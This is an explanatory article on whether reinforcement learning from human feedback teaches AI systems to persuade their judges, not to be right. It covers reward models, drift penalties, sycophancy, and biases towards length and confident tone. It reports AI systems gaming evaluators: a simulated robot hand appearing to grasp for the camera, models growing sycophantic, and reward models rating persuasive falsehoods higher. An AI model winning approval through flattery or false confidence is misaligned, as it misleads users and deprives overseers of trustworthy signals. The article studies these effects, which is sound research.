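# Whether training AI models on human judgement teaches them what persuades the judges

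## How human judgement becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's opinions of its output. People compare outputs and say which they like better, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to produce more of what they liked. Developers use RLHF for tasks such as writing a helpful reply or a readable summary, where a person can recognise success but nobody can write down a formula for it. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. It depends on people preferring better output, but they sometimes prefer an output for other reasons.

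In an early example from 2017, OpenAI and the safety team of DeepMind, another AI company, trained simulated robots on human comparisons. One robot was supposed to grasp an object while evaluators watched through a camera. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the image to help the evaluators judge depth. The program need not have known about the camera or intended to fool anyone. The evaluators approved of images that looked like grasping, and the robot could produce them by putting its hand in the right spot without picking anything up.

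### From comparisons to a reward

The system being trained is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability to each possible action in a situation or, for a language model, to each possible answer to a prompt. A *judge* is the person, or the AI model standing in for a person, whose judgement of an answer provides the reward.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure used to train OpenAI's robots. The researchers showed contractors two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors could also call the clips equal or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. Each judgement took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. One simulated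 robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

The policy itself needs far more practice than that (about 70 hours of simulated experience for the backflip), and nobody can watch and rate all of it. So the next step is to fit a *reward model*, a separate network that predicts the judges' verdicts and can then score any attempt in their place. The usual rule for fitting it is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. Each item gets a number $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

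$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The predicted chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

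This formula has no term for truth. $r$ is whatever number best explains the choices, so if judges reliably favour the longer of two answers, length raises $r$. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. That accounts for random errors, but not for a camera angle that misleads every rater in the same direction.

In the last step, the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This fails without some restraint, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for answers unlike those it was trained on. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and varied how strongly they optimised for the reward model's scores. Human labelers judged that light optimisation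 improved the summaries but heavier optimisation made them worse. Eventually, the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote the penalised reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

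$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho$ is the policy before training, $\pi$ is the policy now, and $\beta$ sets how severe the penalty is. An answer that is as likely as it was before costs nothing, and the cost grows as training makes an answer more likely. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best possible policy under this penalty has a simple form:

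$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So training reweights answers that the starting policy could already give. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores higher by $\beta$, it ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other. If it scores higher by $3\beta$, it ends up about twenty times as likely. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but not the direction, so a convincing mistake with a high score has its probability multiplied by the same factor as a good answer with the same score.

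*Best-of-n* selection is the simplest case because it involves no reinforcement learning. It draws $n$ answers from the starting policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. Where ties are rare, this causes a drift of about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.8 for the best of 16. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy to continue stories in a cheerful tone and let it drift by 10. Selection alone would require picking the best of roughly 60,000 answers to drift that far, so training can change a policy's output much more than choosing among a modest number of samples.

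*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that became standard for chatbots. The researchers used it to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first trained the model to imitate answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt (nine answers make 36 pairs). The researchers trained the reward model on these rankings and then ran the penalised optimisation. Contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT's answers to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

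RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places it beside instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which covers tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Judges still make those comparisons, so their errors can still enter the training.

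### Whose verdicts

Paid annotators, ordinary users and AI models all supply judgements for training, and a finding about one group may well not hold for another.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as annotators, screened them with a test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Pairs of these contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, where guessing would give about half. People who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors did, so the policy had not merely learned the quirks of 40 individuals, though it may have learned quirks that most people share. The annotators did not write most of the prompts, so they had to infer what the user wanted. Their verdicts also depended on their instructions, which put helpfulness to the user first during training and prioritized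 truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

Ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button know what they meant by their question. But nobody trains them to judge answers or checks their ratings, they often see only one answer, and many ask a question because they do not know the answer. A thumbs-up may record relief or amusement as easily as a considered opinion.

AI judges are fast and cheap, so experimenters often use them when thousands of human verdicts would cost too much. They range from language models instructed to grade answers to much simpler programs. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used it as a mock labeler for cheerful text. People preferred the output of a policy trained on human verdicts to the output of one trained with the classifier in 77% of comparisons. A modern language model is a much better stand-in for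 people than this narrow classifier. Still, AI judges and people can have different weaknesses, so applying a result from one to the other takes further evidence. A reward model falls between the two because it is a machine fitted to human ratings, and its errors are partly the raters' and partly its own.

### Gold labels and error rates

Rising approval does not show whether the answers have improved. Ziegler and colleagues noticed this problem in their own evaluation, which used the same pool of people as the training. They warned that their models were "incentivized to exploit idiosyncracies of the labeling process".

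An experimenter needs a *gold label*, which is the true verdict on an answer, known to the experimenters but hidden from the training process. Christiano and colleagues had something close to this. They trained policies on video games and robot tasks without showing them the true score, which the researchers could see. They could also replace the contractors who compared clips of behaviour with a program that always favoured the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, the contractors' comparisons were typically only slightly less effective than the program's, and on one task they worked better. Approval tracked quality well on these tasks, where most people can assess the behaviour by watching a short clip.

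With gold labels one can split a judge's performance into two rates. The *true-positive rate* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts as right, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as right. Invented figures show why one needs both:

| | Answers that are right | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Approval | Right among accepted answers |
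|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% | 69% |
| After training, better answers | 70% | 90% | 40% | 75% | 84% |
| After training, more convincing mistakes | 50% | 90% | 60% | 75% | 60% |

Approval rises by ten points in both cases. A developer who sees only the approval column cannot tell which of the two has happened.

### Persuasion triggers, warning signs and good evidence

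A *persuasion trigger* is a feature of an answer that raises a judge's approval whether or not the answer is correct. Length can be one. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether other people preferred the edited version and whether two reward models scored it higher. People preferred it for 84.1% of the edits, and the larger reward model scored it higher for 82.8%. For edits that shortened the summary, those figures were 76.4% and 62.6%. The reward model gave some credit for extra words even when a person had improved the summary by cutting them.

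A *warning sign* is a feature that lowers a judge's approval by making them suspect error or manipulation, rightly or wrongly. In the robot experiment, the white lines could make a gap between hand and object a warning sign by letting evaluators see it. A policy can then close the gap by grasping the object, or hide it by finding another position where it doesn't show. A judge who looks only for gaps will reward both.

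Persuasion is not in itself a fault, since a proof rightly persuades a reader who checks its steps. A feature of an answer is good evidence if it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones, and if the judge gives it about as much weight as that difference deserves. Good evidence helps a judge accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, whereas persuasion that works regardless of truth leads the judge to accept more of both.

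In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model has learned to do a task well or to persuade its judges. The summarising models that Ziegler and colleagues trained on human preferences learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Copied sentences are usually true to their source. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by imitation. Copying was therefore decent evidence of accuracy, though an accurate sentence can still miss the point of the article. But the labelers also preferred these summaries to human-written ones, 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news, and the researchers suspected that some labelers checked mainly for copying because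 this was quick.

### The argument in four premises

The worry that training on human judgement teaches persuasion rests on four claims.

1. Judges err in regular ways: some features win or lose their approval independently of whether the answer is right.
2. Optimisation amplifies whatever earns approval, including those features.
3. The policy comes to represent its judge. It holds information about what the judge will approve and uses that information in choosing its answers.
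4. The judges' verdicts then say less about the quality of the answers than they did before.

Each of these premises can be true or false separately. If judges made only the random slips that Christiano and colleagues allowed for, their errors would not favor any particular feature, and the first premise would be false. Judges might also have strong biases that a given round of training doesn't amplify, because the drift penalty is severe or because the starting policy rarely produces the answers that would exploit them. The robot hand example supports the first two premises but leaves the third open, since a policy can learn a habit that happens to please the evaluators without having a model of them.

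The fourth premise also does not follow from the other three. If the judge is careful, right answers may be the most reliable way for a policy that represents the judge well to win approval, and the verdicts would still track quality. The verdicts can also lose their value without any such representation, because a habit of writing more convincingly, whatever the content, could produce the result in the bottom row of the table.

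## What wins a judge's approval besides being right

Judges make mistakes. Pairs of OpenAI's contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of the comparisons they made for InstructGPT. The first premise is that many of these mistakes lean in the same direction, which matters because mistakes in different directions mostly cancel out.

### Random errors and regular errors

Suppose 101 people each compare a right answer with a wrong one, and each has a 60% chance of choosing the right one. If their errors are independent, the majority chooses correctly about 98% of the time. But suppose the wrong answer has a feature that appeals to almost everyone, such as a confident tone, and each person's chance of choosing correctly falls to 40%. The majority then chooses the wrong answer about 98% of the time, and asking another thousand people makes that even more likely.

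A reward model pools verdicts in a similar way. If random slips reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of the verdicts, a preference that would have been $P$ shows up in the data as

$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

If judges slip at random on 10% of verdicts, a 75% preference for the better answer shrinks to 70%. As long as slips affect fewer than half of verdicts, the better answer still wins more often than it loses, and with enough data the reward model can learn which answer is better. A systematic error shifts the preference in the same direction for every answer that has a certain feature. If the shift is large enough that the worse answer wins more often, more data only helps the reward model learn the error.

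Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2022 that "Human raters make systematic errors—regular, compactly describable, predictable errors." If so, a reward model that predicts people's ratings better will also reproduce their errors more faithfully. The remark is item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, and he also claimed there that perfectly maximising such ratings would kill the people who gave them. The argument about reward models doesn't depend on that claim, only on the errors being regular.

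How much the errors matter depends on their size and where they occur. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a published dialogue about item 20, one participant asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. The other replies that small errors are fine if the model is roughly right everywhere, but that in many situations people's ratings are very far from what they want. Researchers have since measured several features that persuade judges, mostly in ordinary chatbot answers, where the errors are probably milder.

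### Agreement

Besides being right, the best-known way for an answer to win approval is to agree with the person asking. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair as if they had written the request themselves. The researchers had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to predict each crowdworker's choice from a weighted sum of these features.

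The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though truthful answers also won more often, other things being equal. GPT-4 supplied the feature labels, and it could miss a falsehood just as a crowdworker could. The regression would then underestimate how much truth counted.

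Agreeing with a user who is right is not an error at all. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated sound claims from unsound ones. This team, mostly at Meta, took HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Chatbot Arena comes from a public website where visitors vote between answers from two models, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. (In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three human labelers 92% of the time.)

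| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable | Gap | Gap where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable, which was the most common outcome in all three datasets. Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate. The gap was about 14 points for valid factual claims in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. These figures weaken the claim that people generally prefer flattery.

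The last column contains a large exception. Arena visitors who made an unsound claim about morals or their dealings with other people favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The Arena gap also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters may simply pick the answer they personally like, while the Community Alignment task may prompt annotators to think about values. The gaps do not control for other features of the answers, so some of the preference for agreeable answers may be a preference for longer or friendlier ones.

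### Confidence and hesitation

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone by giving language models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers for overall quality, and another marked errors. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

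| Tone the model had instructions to use | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one | Crowdworkers' false-positive rate, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that every answer the crowdworkers marked did contain an error. Even on that generous assumption, they missed about nine in ten of the assertive answers that were wrong. They found the most errors in the hesitant answers. Those answers had the fewest errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' own figures are less certain than they look, because 300 answers across five writing styles leaves about 60 per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only a handful of answers. But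 the crowdworkers missed many errors in every style.

Assertive answers got slightly higher quality ratings, and hesitant ones got the lowest of all. Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68 across the answers, although Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may also strike people as more assertive. Hesitation thus misled raters by lowering their approval of answers that were more often accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether people dislike uncertainty as such, because a model told to sound defensive and ignorant does not write like a careful expert who says which parts of an answer are in doubt. Those instructions also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers had to leave refusals out when comparing error rates.

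General impressions influenced the error marks too. In another test, the researchers showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different question. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers, even though being off topic didn't make their facts any less true. When crowdworkers gave a single overall score, a refusal to answer lowered it much more than a factual error did.

### Length, polish and the public arena

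As the last section described, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model undervalued edits that shortened a summary. People can favour length too. The crowdworkers who rated answers for Hosking and colleagues preferred longer ones until repetition became a problem. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) fitted reward models to HH-RLHF and found a correlation of 0.16 between an answer's length and its score. He took this to confirm the length bias that Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied in *A Long Way to Go*. At that correlation, length accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores, and some of that is surely deserved, since a longer answer can contain more of what the user wanted.

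Reward models also respond to other features of style. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open-source reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF. After training, the model scored eloquent answers 0.81 points higher than comparable ones, and harmless answers 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. When the researchers rewrote answers in a more positive tone, the model's scores agreed less with people's choices. But the reward for eloquence was larger before the training on HH-RLHF, at 1.40 points, so training on human judgements can evidently reduce a model's reward for eloquence as well as create it.

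Chatbot Arena's operators have tried to remove such effects by statistics. Their ranking rests on the Bradley-Terry model, and the correction for style adds a second difference to the one between the models' scores $r$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left[(r_A - r_B) + \gamma (s_A - s_B)\right]}}$$

Here $s$ measures a countable feature of the answer, such as its length or the number of headings and lists, and the site estimates $\gamma$, the weight voters seem to give that feature, from the votes. The site can then rank models by $r$ alone, which estimates how they would do if their answers looked alike. However, a model whose answers are long because they are thorough loses some credit it deserves, and flattery or false confidence is much harder to count than headings.

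Votes are valuable to developers, so developers have a reason to aim for whatever wins them. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation, and it took second place on the site. Meta had released a different version to the public, which ranked far lower when the site's operators added it. The rankings show that two versions of one model can differ widely in votes, but they can't show whether the tuned version was less accurate, because nobody had gold labels for the visitors' questions.

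### How firmly judges hold their verdicts

Triggers with an effect of only a few percentage points can still decide a comparison if the judge has no firm view. Wu tested how firm judges' views are by adapting an experiment from psychology. In the original, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

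Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each of them 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page displayed the chosen answer and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page instead displayed the rejected answer, labelled as the participant's choice. Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant chose an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

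The experiment undermines the common safeguard of asking annotators to explain their verdicts, because a developer may get fluent reasons that had nothing to do with the choice. It does not show that 91% of human verdicts are worthless, since real annotation sites don't swap answers and the participants' original choices may have been sensible. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet, as 40% showed some awareness, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. The experiment also doesn't identify a feature that wins approval, so it is not direct evidence of regular errors.

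Wu calmly told fifteen language models acting as judges that they had preferred the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in between 4% and 33%. The models could still see their earlier reasoning, which helped them resist. When Wu removed the reasoning and left only the choice, one model, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5% of the false claims to accepting 51.7%. Open pressure was much more effective than calm misstatement: when Wu said that the other answer was much better and asked for a second look, a typical model gave up its verdict 91% of the time. Wu did not put the human participants under the same pressure, so this result covers only AI judges.

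Wu also deliberately reversed some of the HH-RLHF labels and trained new reward models on the result. Reversing a random 30% of the labels changed the smaller reward model's preference on about 20% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% that were closest calls changed it on 40%, nearly as many as reversing half of all labels at random. Wu concludes that structured errors do far more damage than random ones, but reversing the 30% of labels with the clearest preferences, which is also a structured error, changed only 23%. The damage was greatest when the errors fell on close calls, where a confident tone or an agreeable opening seems most likely to sway a judge.

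### Asking whether people are convinced is cheap

Developers could avoid many of these errors by having experts check every answer, but this is expensive. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, pointed out that it is much easier to find out whether an explanation persuaded someone than whether it was correct. A developer can ask the person whether they were persuaded, but checking the explanation requires somebody who knows the subject and has time.

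Barnes estimated that $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations with ordinary people at $20 an hour, each followed by a question about their opinion. If an expert charged $200 an hour and needed an hour to check one explanation (both figures are invented), the same money would buy half a million checks, one sixtieth as many. Barnes noted that the opinions people report right after a conversation may not last or affect what they do. That is a serious drawback for someone trying to change public opinion, but it makes no difference in RLHF, because the reward comes from the immediate verdict.

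### Are people hard to fool?

Barnes also reports an argument against the whole worry. Human evolution favoured both people who could manipulate others and people who could resist manipulation, so we should not expect a stranger to have easy ways to change what somebody does in important matters. Evidence on political persuasion fits this. Canvassing seems to have small effects, and where studies have found that propaganda moved votes, the shift was often only one or two percentage points, though the exposure was usually brief as well. People may also adapt. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported an experiment in which an AI became less persuasive to participants as the experiment went on, perhaps because they had begun to recognise its style.

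This argument is strongest where people have something to lose, such as a voter's loyalties or a buyer's money. A crowdworker comparing two product descriptions loses nothing by believing the wrong one. The model can win that comparison without changing anyone's convictions, because its answer only has to look slightly better than the other one. So people could be very hard to talk out of their politics and still let through most of the factual errors in a confident how-to guide.

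A judge who can't check the facts may do well to give fluency and confidence some trust, since people who know a subject usually write about it more clearly and with less hesitation. The tone experiment partly supports this. The researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of the answers in complex, technical language and 25.0% of those in very simple language. Confidence, however, was misleading in that experiment, because the models had been instructed to sound sure of themselves whether or not their answers were right. A confident tone is a useful cue only when it depends on how much the writer knows.

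In experiments on political persuasion, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that prompting models to pack their arguments with information made the models more persuasive but less accurate. AISI cautions that this does not show that false claims are more convincing than true ones. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones. Someone who takes a lot of information as a sign of knowledge would still accept more falsehoods.

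Judges' ability to see past such cues depends on what they know, what they can look up and how much time they have. The contractors who compared robot clips needed only a few seconds, because success was visible. Sharma and colleagues tested a much harder case with 266 common misconceptions. Five crowdworkers compared each pair of answers. One answer corrected the misconception with an explanation, and the other agreed with it persuasively. The persuasive answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, and the crowdworkers were not allowed to look anything up. They still tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and people who did might well have done worse, because the persuasive answer would have flattered them by agreeing. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 also usually rated the explained correction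 higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it rated the persuasive falsehood higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it rated the falsehood higher for 95% of all the misconceptions.

Access to sources does not help much if judges lack the time to use them. The crowdworkers who missed most of the errors in assertive answers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across the study's tasks was a little over £13 an hour. At that rate, they spent less than three minutes on each pair, though they had to read the prompt and both answers and look for seven kinds of error.

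## Why optimisation increases whatever earns approval

Most features that win a judge's approval have small effects. The second premise is that training turns such small advantages into strong habits. For a policy that reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and drift, this follows from a short calculation that does not depend on any intention to persuade.

### The rate at which a feature spreads

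The best policy under the drift penalty reweights the starting policy's answers by $e^{r/\beta}$. Write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. When $\lambda$ rises slightly, answers that score above the policy's current average become more likely and answers that score below it become less likely:

$$\frac{d\,\pi_\lambda(y)}{d\lambda}=\pi_\lambda(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r_\lambda\bigr)$$

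Here $\bar r_\lambda$ is the average score of the policy's answers at that strength of optimisation. Now take any measurable feature $g$ of an answer, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. The average of $g$ is the sum of $g(y)\,\pi_\lambda(y)$ over all possible answers, so it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\bar g_\lambda}{d\lambda}=\sum_y g(y)\,\pi_\lambda(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r_\lambda\bigr)=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(g,r)$$

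Optimisation increases a feature if its covariance with the reward is positive, meaning that answers with more of the feature tend to score higher, and decreases it if the covariance is negative. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and use it to explain sycophancy. In a study that trained models to persuade, the tactics most associated with reward were also the ones the models came to use more.

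An invented example shows how a small advantage adds up. Suppose half of a policy's answers to a question are right and half sound confident, independently of each other. Being right adds 1 to an answer's score, and sounding confident adds 0.24. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that 0.24 gives a confident-sounding answer a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal one.

| Strength of optimisation ($\lambda$) | Answers that are right | Answers that sound confident |
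|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 56% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 77% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 92% |

At first the share of right answers grows about four times as fast as the share of confident ones. By $\lambda = 5$ nearly all the answers are right, so that share has little room to grow, and the share of confident answers is growing about six times as fast as the share of right ones, even though the judges' preferences haven't changed. If the policy had started with only wrong answers, reweighting could not have produced a right one, but confidence would have spread exactly as in the table.

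A feature can also spread without anyone liking it. If thorough answers score well and tend to be long, answers will get longer even if the judges don't care about length. The covariance measures only whether the feature and the reward vary together in the policy's current answers.

### When persuasion lowers quality

Whether the spread of persuasive features does any harm depends on how they relate to quality. Suppose each answer has a quality $Q$ and a persuasiveness $P$, both of which follow a bell curve, and a judge gives it the score

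$$S = Q + bP$$

where $b$ is the weight the judge gives to persuasiveness. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected change in quality under best-of-16 selection is

$$1.77 \times \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Q,S)}{\mathrm{SD}(S)}$$

and the same formula with $P$ in place of $Q$ gives the change in persuasiveness. In the simplest case, $Q$ and $P$ are unrelated, both have a standard deviation of 1, and $b$ is 0.5. The variance of $S$ is then $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$, its standard deviation is 1.12, and quality rises by $1.77/1.12 = 1.58$. The table compares this with two other cases.

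| Case | Change in score | Change in quality | Change in persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and persuasiveness unrelated, $b = 0.5$ | +1.97 | +1.58 | +0.79 |
| The same, but quality has a standard deviation of only 0.2 | +0.95 | +0.13 | +1.64 |
| Quality and persuasiveness in conflict (correlation −0.8), $b = 2$ | +2.37 | −0.79 | +1.58 |

When quality and persuasiveness are unrelated, rewarding persuasion costs little. Selection by quality alone would have raised quality by 1.77 instead of 1.58.

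In the middle row, the policy's answers are all about equally good, perhaps because the questions are too hard for it. Selecting among them therefore raises the score mostly by favouring persuasive answers. The answers do get very slightly better, but a developer who judged progress by the score would greatly overestimate the improvement. This may have happened in a disputed experiment on reading comprehension, in which people's approval rose while accuracy barely improved.

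Quality falls only in the last row, which is also where the score rises most. With standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ between quality and persuasiveness, the covariance of quality with the score is $1 + b\rho$, so quality falls when

$$b\rho < -1$$

A correlation cannot go below −1, so this requires $b$ to be greater than 1. The judge must give persuasiveness more weight than quality, and persuasive answers must also tend to be worse. Persuasiveness and quality may conflict in this way when nobody can answer the question, because a confident invention leaves out the doubt that an honest answer admits.

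The condition is easier to meet when quality varies less than persuasiveness. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 and $b$ is 0.5, as in the middle row, quality falls when the correlation is below −0.4. A mild conflict between quality and persuasiveness therefore does more damage on questions where the policy has little room to improve.

### From a judge's bias to a sycophantic policy

Shapira and colleagues apply the covariance result to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Suppose a policy agrees with such a belief in a share $p$ of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ among the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average among the correcting ones. Optimisation then changes the agreeing share by

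$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

The agreeing share grows if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Under light optimisation, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average score. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the policy almost always corrects the user or almost always agrees, so a model that consistently gives the correct answer is somewhat protected from this shift.

The reward gap comes from the judges' preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that judges prefer one to the other. If people's preferences fit that model, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average of these log-odds.

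Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average than corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so servile that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average score is slightly lower because the rare heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins. Light optimisation would therefore reduce sycophancy, even though judges preferred the sycophantic answer in most comparisons.

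The proofs assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern of scores, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Even if people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, a bias towards agreement still produces a reward gap if the bias is large enough compared with the fitting errors.

The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and either added a user's wrong guess or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored them all with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

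The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the reward favoured correcting the user on most prompts. The figure was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Some of the measured preference for agreement may be a preference for a warmer or more assertive style, because the two sets of instructions produced different styles and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment.

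They next applied best-of-$n$ selection to answers from a separate policy. As $n$ grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on prompts where it favoured correction. This supports the central prediction for reward models fitted to human ratings, and it shows that the same process can make answers better or worse depending on what the reward favours. A policy trained with full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training, but this comparison involves only one trained policy, so it is weaker evidence about the cause.

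Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training produces more sycophantic policies when people rate answers to their own questions than when independent judges do the rating, because people may favour answers that share their own mistakes. The preference of Chatbot Arena visitors for answers that agreed with their own unsound moral claims is consistent with this conjecture but does not test it.

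Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops optimisation from increasing agreement is

$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

If every agreeing answer scored one point more than every correcting answer, the penalty would be one point. The researchers prove that this penalty produces the policy closest to the ordinary result of training among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy. The penalty would not remove sycophancy that the starting policy already had.

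They have not tested the correction themselves, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-$n$ selection. The correction is hard to apply in practice because a developer must be able to tell when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with the user. Agreement can be implicit, as when an answer mentions only the facts that suit the user. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

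### Approval that rises past the peak

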